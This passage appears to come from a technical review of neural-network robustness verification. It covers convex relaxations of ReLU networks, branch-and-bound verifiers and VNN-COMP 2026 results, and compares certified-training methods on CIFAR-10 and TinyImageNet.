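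The theorem is too weak to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation. It rules out only a network that certifies all three points at every radius up to the one where the intervals touch. For any single radius r below 1, the 2019 theorem gives a network that certifies all three points. Applying it to the function 1 − |x| with η smaller than 1 − r gives bounds with the right sign at each point. The two theorems are consistent because a network that works at one radius may fail at a radius closer to 1.

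A second result covers radii that leave space between the intervals, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. By Theorem 4.6, for any radius α above 0 and up to 1, no such network has interval certificates at radius α for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, the limit applies from nine points onwards. For any set of labelled points on a line, some network with one hidden layer classifies them all robustly (Proposition 5.13), but intervals may not be able to prove it.

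### What triangles can certify

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) extend the question to tighter relaxations in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call a relaxation precise for a network if, for every input box, its lower and upper bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the output. They ask which continuous functions made of straight pieces can be represented by a finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. "Yes" in the table means that every function of that type can be represented this way.

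| Type of function | Intervals | CROWN with a fixed slope of 0 or 1 | Triangle relaxation | Multi-neuron relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, never decreasing or never increasing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, any shape | no | open | open | yes |
| Several variables, convex and monotone | no | no | no | not covered |

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains the outputs of several neurons jointly, so it lies outside Salman and colleagues' framework. For functions of one variable, a network with one hidden layer is enough if the relaxation constrains all its neurons jointly.

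The triangle relaxation is also precise for more of the networks that encode the same function. A convex function of one variable is a sum of ReLUs, and each bend comes from a ReLU that opens to the left or the right. The triangle is precise for every combination of directions, so a function with ten bends has 1,024 precise networks, whereas CROWN with its lower slope fixed at 0 is precise for only one network of a standard form. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations might therefore find better networks, if the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues described could be solved.

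With two variables, no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) with a precise triangle relaxation (Theorem 20), so no other single-neuron relaxation is precise for it either. The true range over a box is easy to find by hand, because the function is largest when both inputs are at their upper limits and smallest when both are at their lower limits.

The simplest network for the maximum is y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle allows an output of up to (x − y + 1)/2. The relaxation's upper bound on the total is then

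y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2

while the true maximum is 1.

A larger network doesn't avoid this error. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear within each. So somewhere on the line x = y there is a small square in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues prove that within this square the triangle relaxation of the whole network is no tighter than that of the simplest network. Rescaling the square then gives the calculation above.

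However, the error shrinks as the square gets smaller. On a square of side s, the simplest network's upper bound is too high by s/2. The 2019 approximation theorem also holds for triangles, because they are at least as tight as intervals. So for any η > 0, some network for the maximum has an error below η on every box. Theorem 20 rules out an error of exactly zero, but a classifier needs only a positive lower bound on each margin.

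So none of these theorems sets a minimum certified error for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and Salman and colleagues' caveat still applies. If the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, some network can be accurate and easy to certify, even with intervals. The theorems don't show that such a network is small enough to use or that gradient descent can find it. Baader and colleagues are more pessimistic and suggest that training may need more than single-neuron relaxations, but they didn't test any trained networks.

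## How can a verifier get past the barrier?

Salman and colleagues trace the barrier to the box around each layer's pre-activations, the build-up of loose bounds from layer to layer, and the error that each unstable ReLU adds. Semidefinite verifiers reduce the error from the box, but they are slow. Other researchers have relaxed each neuron together with the weights that feed it, relaxed several neurons jointly, or split unstable neurons into their on and off cases. The strongest verifiers of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on splitting.

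### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's output only to its pre-activation. In 2018 Ross Anderson and colleagues relaxed the ReLU together with the affine function before it, so that the constraints involve the neuron's inputs directly. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues built fast verifiers on this idea in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020).

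The two-neuron example shows what the change gains. The first neuron computes z1 = max(0, x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the upper side of its triangle is z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. A stronger inequality also holds:

z1 ≤ 1 + x2

If the neuron is off, its output is 0, and 1 + x2 is never negative. If it is on, its output is x1 + x2, and x1 is at most 1. The same argument gives z1 ≤ 1 + x1, and the triangle's upper side is just the average of the two. For the second neuron, z2 = max(0, x1 − x2), the corresponding inequalities are z2 ≤ 1 + x1 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2. Therefore

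z1 + z2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2

The margin 2.5 − z1 − z2 is then at least 0.5, its true minimum. This certifies the point, which no verifier within Salman and colleagues' framework can do.

For the general rule, suppose that each input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ and that every weight is positive. (For a negative weight, swap the two ends of that input's range.) Let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in a set I are at their lower ends and all the others are at their upper ends. Choose a set I and one more input h so that ℓ(I) is at least 0, but moving h to its lower end as well would make the pre-activation negative. Each such choice gives an inequality:

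z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),  with the sum over the inputs in I

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and the bounds on the inputs, define the smallest convex set that contains all the neuron's input-output pairs over the box.

The new relaxation can be much tighter than the triangle. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half of them are at 1 and half at −1. The pre-activation is 0, so the true output is 0. The triangle allows any output from 0 to 50, while the new relaxation allows only 0 because it is exact at every corner of the input box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the difference between the two upper limits can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

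### Finding the right inequality

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ × C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) of them, which is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

A verifier can add these inequalities as needed. It first solves the linear program with triangles only, then adds an inequality that the solution violates. Finding such an inequality is called separation. The algorithm sorts the inputs by how far along their ranges they are, lowest first, and adds them to I in that order. It stops at the first input that would make ℓ negative, and that input is h. The resulting inequality is the tightest at the current solution, so if the solution satisfies it, the solution satisfies all of them. With sorting, separation takes time of order n log n for n inputs, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce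 this to order n.

In the two-neuron example, the triangle program's solution is x = (1, 0), with both outputs at 1.5. For the first neuron, x2 is halfway along its range and x1 is at the top, so I contains x2, and h is x1. This gives z1 ≤ 1 + x2. The bound is 1 at this point, so the output of 1.5 violates it. The same steps for the second neuron give z2 ≤ 1 − x2. After one round, the program has both inequalities it needs.

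Because separation is fast, a verifier can in theory solve the relaxation in polynomial time despite its exponential size. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' linear-programming algorithm, OptC2V, uses the full relaxation. Their faster algorithm, FastC2V, sends linear bounds backwards through the network, as Fast-Lin and DeepPoly do, and changes the bounds as it goes.

A backward pass can use only one upper bound per neuron, and the choice affects the result. In the example, z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2 give the exact margin of 0.5. The bounds z1 ≤ 1 + x1 and z2 ≤ 1 + x1 are also valid but give −1.5, which is worse than the triangles' −0.5.

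In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on networks from ERAN, a public verification toolkit. FastC2V, a propagation method without a linear-programming solver, certified more images than the best possible triangle-based verifier, which solves the relaxed problem exactly for every neuron. It therefore passed the limit that Salman and colleagues had measured with 22 years of processor time.

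The new relaxation also avoids the impossibility result that Baader and colleagues proved for triangles and max(x, y), because that theorem covers only relaxations that constrain a neuron through its pre-activation alone. For the network y + z, where z = max(0, x − y) and x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 3/2. The new inequalities include z ≤ 1 − y, which gives the exact bound, y + z ≤ 1.

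### Relaxing several neurons jointly

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one neuron at a time, which can lose the relationship between neurons. Suppose two neurons with outputs z1 and z2 both compute max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, but at x = 0 the relaxation allows z1 = 1/2 and z2 = 0. A relaxation of both neurons together would include the constraint z1 = z2.

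Gagandeep Singh and colleagues proposed the first multi-neuron relaxation, k-ReLU, in 2019. It takes groups of at most k unstable neurons and looks for linear constraints that link all the pre-activations and outputs in a group. Mark Müller and colleagues published another multi-neuron method, PRIMA, in 2022.

Grouping neurons helps only if the verifier also uses constraints on how their pre-activations depend on one another. In the two-neuron example, a joint relaxation over the square of pre-activation bounds is no tighter than the two triangles, because each pre-activation can take any value within its bounds regardless of the other. A joint relaxation over the diamond of pre-activations that the inputs can produce includes the constraint z1 + z2 ≤ 2 and certifies the point.

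Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, report that multi-neuron relaxations are more precise in practice but take much more computation. However, in several cases Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' algorithms certified more images than kPoly, a slower verifier based on the multi-neuron relaxation k-ReLU. One weakness of k-ReLU is that it groups only unstable neurons. The simplest network for max(x, y) has only one such neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives the same bound of 3/2. Mao and colleagues analyse a stronger version whose constraints may also include stable neurons.

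### Can a joint relaxation be exact?

A verifier can always enlarge its groups of neurons, so experiments can't show whether multi-neuron relaxations have a limit of their own. Mao and colleagues answer this question for the strongest such relaxation, which treats all the neurons in a layer jointly and uses the smallest convex set for each layer.

With one hidden layer, this relaxation is exact, because the margin is then a linear function of the hidden outputs. But exact verification is NP-hard even in that case, so no efficient algorithm can solve this relaxation in general unless P = NP. Practical methods have to use smaller groups.

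With more layers, the relaxation can fail even if computation is free. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and these first-layer outputs:

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5),  u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

The network can reach (2, 0), from x = (−1, −1), and (0, 2), from x = (−1, 1). It can't reach the midpoint (1, 1), because when both neurons are on, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. The later layers compute

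f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

using four more ReLUs. On the points that the network can reach, f is never below 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where f is 0. The constraints on later layers can't remove that point, since they link only neighbouring layers and no longer refer to the inputs that produced u1 and u2. If the margin is f − 0.5, its true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation gives −0.5.

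Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error as large as we like. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for any convex input region with flat sides. They extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed number of neighbouring layers jointly, and to networks that use sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU. They call this a "universal convex barrier".

They also prove that multi-neuron relaxations can do two things that relaxing each neuron's pre-activation separately can't do, or can't do as efficiently. First, every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network for which a layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact. Second, adding polynomially many neurons is enough to turn a given network into such a form. In the example above, one extra neuron corrects the lower bound. If we replace f with 1 + max(0, f − 1), the output stays the same for every permitted input,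 but the relaxation can no longer go below 1. However, choosing that neuron required already knowing that f is never below 1 on those inputs.

The other way to make the relaxation exact is to divide the input region into parts and relax each one separately. In the worst case, multi-neuron relaxations need fewer parts than single-neuron ones. Cutting the example's square in two at x2 = 0 raises the lower bound on f from 0 to 2/3 in each half, which is enough to certify the margin f − 0.5.

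### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch and bound also divides the problem into parts, usually by fixing the state of a neuron. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the image is certified. If not, the verifier chooses an unstable neuron and creates two branches, one with ẑ ≥ 0 and z = ẑ, and one with ẑ ≤ 0 and z = 0. The neuron is linear in each branch, so the verifier no longer has to relax it to a triangle. The verifier bounds both branches and keeps splitting those whose bounds are still negative. If every branch ends with a positive bound, the network is robust at that image.

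In the two-neuron example, the starting bound on 2.5 − z1 − z2 is −0.5. We split the first neuron. If it is off, only z2 remains, and z2 is at most 2, so the bound rises to 0.5. If it is on, the bound is still −0.5, because at x = (1, 1) the first neuron outputs 2 and the second neuron's triangle allows 1. We therefore split the second neuron in that branch. If both neurons are on, their sum is 2·x1, and if only the first is on, the sum is x1 + x2. Both sums are at most 2, so the bound is 0.5 in each branch. These three branches prove the point robust, so the verifier does not need to check all four combinations of on and off. In large networks, most of the saving comes from branches that the verifier can finish after fixing only a few neurons.

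When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input box itself. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### How a split enters the bound

Early branch-and-bound verifiers often solved a linear program for each branch. α,β-CROWN, developed by Huan Zhang and collaborators, instead propagates linear bounds backwards through the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of its main parts.

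The α part searches for the best slopes of the lower lines. It optimises the bounds on the hidden neurons together with the final bound, which reduces the errors that build up from layer to layer.

The β part handles the splits. Marking a neuron as on removes its triangle, but the verifier must also use the fact that its pre-activation is now at least 0. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + z1, with z1 = max(0, x1 + x2) as before. In the branch where the neuron is on, the margin becomes 0.5 + x1 + x2. Its minimum over the input box is −1.5, at a point where the neuron would really be off. To exclude such points, β-CROWN subtracts β times the pre-activation, for some β ≥ 0. In this branch the pre-activation is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the margin, and

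0.5 + (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it equals 0.5, the true minimum. Each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier adjusts them by gradient steps along with the slopes. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so it can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxed set violate. For example, adding the inequality z1 + z2 ≤ 2 removes the need for splits in the two-neuron example. A later addition, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search. Constraints that link several neurons therefore remain useful even in a verifier that relies on splitting.

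Graphics cards made this approach much faster because they quickly compute matrix products, which make up most of bound propagation. The branches for an image share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed, so the verifier can bound many in one batch. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a MILP solver.

### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural-network verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

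The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that, as in 2025, the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which combines linear bounds, zonotopes, MILP and branch and bound, came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

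The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network size | Inputs that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft component lifetime | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million parameters | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
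| Small image classifiers (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters | 784 to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified-training networks (CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet) | 7-layer convolutional | all pixels | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the 45 that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex in 2017. Reluplex took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Better algorithms account for only part of the speed-up, because hardware has also improved.

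SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that never splits, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. On the collision-avoidance networks, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. On CIFAR-100, it found all 33 known counterexamples but proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. The CIFAR-100 comparison exaggerates the difference because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that CROWN alone could certify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card.

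A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The competition's largest network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 networks are a stronger test because every colour value can vary. But their developers used CROWN in training, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

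### Mistakes in verifiers

A verifier can issue a false certificate if its software has a bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck gave none. False certificates are hard to detect when no tool can find a counterexample, so two benchmarks test for them. One contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. The other encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof, and its designer knows which formulas have solutions.

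Rounding causes a further problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with finite precision, so an answer very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with the same version of one program. This makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't settle which answer is right when different software gives different answers. A longer-term goal is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

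### The cost that remains

Verifiers have passed the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured, at least for networks that are already trained. Those gains don't automatically carry over to training, where a tighter bound can produce a worse network. They also don't remove the exponential worst case. Each split can double the number of branches, and verification is still as hard in theory as it was in 2017. The tightened single-neuron relaxation runs in polynomial time, but it fails to certify some robust points.

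The way a network is written also affects how much computation verification takes. Another competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites existing networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The rewritten networks compute the same functions, but their properties are harder to verify.

For the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The rate was about 1.3% for two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255. At 2/255, it was 6.6% for a standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. Tjeng and colleagues' older MILP verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of images for the CIFAR-10 network they tested. That network was trained with a linear-programming method that leaves few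 neurons unstable, and newer training methods probably leave more. Since undecided images count as uncertified, the wider network's certified error at 2/255 could be up to 14 percentage points higher than its true worst-case error.

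## How accurate and how large are certified networks now?

The best certified error for a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 fell from 46.11% in 2018 to 34.92% in 2026. At 8/255 it fell from 78.22% to 64.16%, but about ten of those fourteen percentage points came in 2018, when Gowal and colleagues trained on interval bounds. The networks have hardly grown since then.

Researchers made most of the later progress by training networks on a mix of interval bounds and attacks, rather than on bounds alone, and proving robustness after training with a branch-and-bound verifier.

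### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Adversarial training minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low, while interval training minimises one that is often far too high. The newer methods aim for an estimate between the two.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs on only a small box inside the ball of allowed perturbations. It runs PGD to find an adversarial image, then draws a box of radius λε around it, moving the box inwards where necessary to keep it inside the ball. The method is adversarial training when λ = 0 and interval training when λ = 1.

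In the two-neuron example, the margin is 3.5 − z1 − z2. Its true minimum is 1.5, but interval bounds over the whole ball give −0.5. Suppose λ is 0.1 and PGD finds the input (1, 0), where the margin is smallest. The small box is then centred at (0.9, 0) with radius 0.1. Each neuron outputs at most 1.1 on this box, so the interval bound is 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3, close to the true minimum.

TAPS, a method from Yuhao Mao and colleagues, splits the network instead. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs of the early layers, and PGD then searches that box of hidden values for the point that gives the highest loss after the later layers. The intervals overestimate the loss and the search underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

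De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a much simpler mixture works as well or better. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss:

L_α = (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L(−J, y)

Here x_adv is the image the attack found, f(x_adv) is the list of its logits, and J is the list of interval lower bounds on the margins, with 0 for the true class. The weight α stays constant throughout training. In most experiments, the attack was a single gradient step from a random start.

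A second version, CC-IBP, averages the margins first and then computes the loss:

L_α = L(−[(1 − α) · m(x_adv) + α · J], y)

where m(x_adv) is the list of margins at the attacked image. With α = 0.1 and the same attack as before, the averaged margin in the two-neuron example is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.3, which happens to equal SABR's bound.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR is also expressive in this sense. They argue that expressivity matters more than the exact formula, and they found that approximating the true worst-case loss more closely did not always produce a better network. The best α depends on the verifier used afterwards, since a less precise verifier needs a network with tighter interval bounds.

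The interval term usually needs very little weight. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a similar loss. Accuracy on clean and attacked images rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term became too weak.

### Why the certificate still holds

Wong and Kolter trained on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss was itself evidence of robustness. The newer losses don't give that assurance. Suppose the attack on the two-neuron network starts at (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. It reports a margin of 3.5 and a loss of 0.03, while the true worst-case loss is 0.20. The interval loss is 0.97, and with α = 0.1 the MTL-IBP loss is

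0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.12

which is below the true worst case. SABR does worse in this case, because both neurons are off throughout its small box and its loss is only 0.03.

Like the random projections of 2018, this can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier computes its own bounds over the full ball after training. If the loss was misleadingly low, the verifier fails to certify the image or finds a counterexample.

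The method depends on a strong verifier, at least at small radii. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255 had a certified error of 48.65% with an incomplete verifier and 36.76% with branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound lowered the error by less than one percentage point, from 65.36% to 64.56%.

### Results from 2018 to 2026

Nearly all recent work uses one network design, CNN7, which has five convolutional layers, a layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. For CIFAR-10 images it has about 230,000 ReLUs, as many as the largest network Gowal and colleagues trained on that dataset in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and Melis and colleagues collected most of the later figures in this table. AD-CERT and CC-Dist are 2026 methods that train a network using a second network. "Retuned" marks results that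 Kaulen and colleagues obtained by searching for better training settings.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Network | Verifier | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Linear-programming bound, 2018 | ResNet, 107,496 ReLUs | Dual bound | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| | CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 230,000 ReLUs | Fast bounds | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| | SABR, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 20.76% | 37.16% |
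| | MTL-IBP, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 19.89% | 36.76% |
| | SABR, retuned 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 18.04% | 35.89% |
| | CC-Dist, 2026 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 18.45% | 35.40% |
| | AD-CERT, 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 20.79% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear-programming bound, 2018 | ResNet, 107,496 ReLUs | Dual bound | 71.33% | 78.22% |
| | IBP, 2018 | Up to 230,000 ReLUs | MILP | 50.51% | 67.96% |
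| | SABR, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 47.62% | 64.87% |
| | MTL-IBP, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 46.65% | 64.56% |
| | IBP, retuned 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| | AD-CERT, 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 46.31% | 64.16% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP, 2021 | CNN7 | Fast bounds | 74.08% | 82.13% |
| | SABR, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 71.15% | 79.54% |
| | MTL-IBP, 2023 | CNN7 | Branch and bound | 62.44% | 73.91% |
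| | AD-CERT, 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 59.94% | 71.81% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 60.25% | 69.33% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP, 2018 | 1.8 million ReLUs | – | 84.04% | 93.87% |

De Palma and colleagues report a large improvement on the previous best certified error on 64×64 ImageNet, which was 90.46%. They also point out that their result is still far from what adversarial training achieves without proofs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on 57.70% of the images at a radius of 4/255, four times the radius used for the certified results.

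### What fairer comparisons changed

Each of these papers tuned its own method carefully but usually copied the figures for other methods from earlier papers. In 2025 Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev published CTBench, which implements the main methods in one software library and tunes each by trying up to 250 combinations of settings. The older methods improved considerably. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified errors of IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and the better of TAPS and STAPS were all between 64.59% and 64.75%. The newer methods still had lower clean errors, with 45.72% for MTL-IBP compared with 51.49% for IBP.

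Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone. A method's settings can usually trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, so a single result per method may reflect which trade-off was chosen. They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

To find these fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation to tune all of each method's settings jointly, choosing each new configuration based on the results so far. Each method had 300 training runs per benchmark. They used fast bounds to compute a provisional certified error for every run, then verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows clean and certified errors on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for one point from each new front.

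| Method | Earlier publication | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 33.16% / 47.15% | 32.51% / 44.01% | 30.82% / 44.01% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.48% / 46.03% | 32.40% / 42.89% | 23.67% / 39.06% |
| SABR | 20.76% / 37.16% | 22.14% / 36.39% | 19.85% / 35.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 19.89% / 36.76% | 21.18% / 35.59% | 20.13% / 35.46% |

CROWN-IBP gained the most. Later researchers had dropped its gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one because they considered it unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it essential for good results. SABR and MTL-IBP are still clearly ahead at this radius. SABR is usually better when low clean error matters more, and MTL-IBP reaches the lowest certified errors.

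At 8/255, by contrast, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. On MNIST at 0.3, plain interval training gave their lowest certified error, 6.00%.

Researchers in this field often choose their training settings using results on the test set, which makes published results look better than they are. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the figures comparable, but they also tested the effect of this practice. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, the resulting fronts were worse in every comparison at 2/255 and in almost every one at 8/255. The certificates for individual test images remain valid after test-set tuning, but their average becomes a poor estimate for new images.

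Retraining a network from different random starting points also changed its certified and clean accuracies, with standard deviations of up to half a percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues therefore count a difference as significant only if it is larger than half a percentage point.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks have much lower clean errors than certified ones, so two recent methods use them as teachers in knowledge distillation. The network being trained, called the student, learns to imitate the teacher as well as to fit the labels.

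Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses a teacher with the same CNN7 design as the student. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's:

L = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L(−J, y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The teacher classifies the clean image and the student classifies the attacked one, so the student learns to give the teacher's answer for the clean image even when the image is attacked. The interval term does not use the teacher.

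The imitation term also gives the student a definite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to two classes, the term is smallest when the student's logits for them differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy always favors a larger margin, because it keeps falling as the true class's logit grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a definite target makes training smoother, though they don't test that explanation separately.

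AD-CERT has the lowest certified errors among the ReLU networks compared on all five benchmarks, including 1.47% on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1 and 6.02% at 0.3. However, its gains over the best earlier figures on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet average only 0.37 percentage points, which is within the variation Kaulen and colleagues measured between training runs. Their retuned MTL-IBP also did about two and a half points better than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, without a teacher.

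The other method, CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, which are the values entering its last layer. The imitation loss mixes the features of the attacked image with interval bounds on the features, using the same weight α as CC-IBP. In the published results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has a lower clean error than AD-CERT but a slightly higher certified error.

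Melis and colleagues reran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teachers and settings. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified error of 34.80% and CC-Dist had 40.20%. De Palma's own CC-Dist network had 35.40%. Melis and colleagues note that the most important settings matched De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

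### What keeps the networks small?

Interval bounds are fast to compute. Finding good settings is a bigger obstacle because it means training hundreds of networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' search took 96 hours for IBP, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds. The search for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet took 1,577 hours on some of the fastest graphics cards available.

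A bigger difficulty is that interval bounds loosen as networks grow. If the weights stay the same size, doubling the number of inputs to a neuron doubles the radius of its interval, and each further layer multiplies the radius again. Training must counteract this growth, so current methods start from weights chosen to be small and penalise intervals that expand too quickly.

Depth seems harder to manage than width. Kaulen and colleagues compared five designs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A CNN7 with twice as many filters gave very good results for every method, and some standard CNN7s and five-layer networks also reached the combined fronts. They don't mention any nine-layer network on those fronts. The comparison used a shorter verification limit of 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

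Verifying a trained network takes further computing time. α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, or about 130 hours to check one network on all 10,000 test images. The interval-trained networks took about 7 seconds per image. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from about 1,300 hours to 208 and barely changed which configurations were on the front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing networks that can be verified quickly instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

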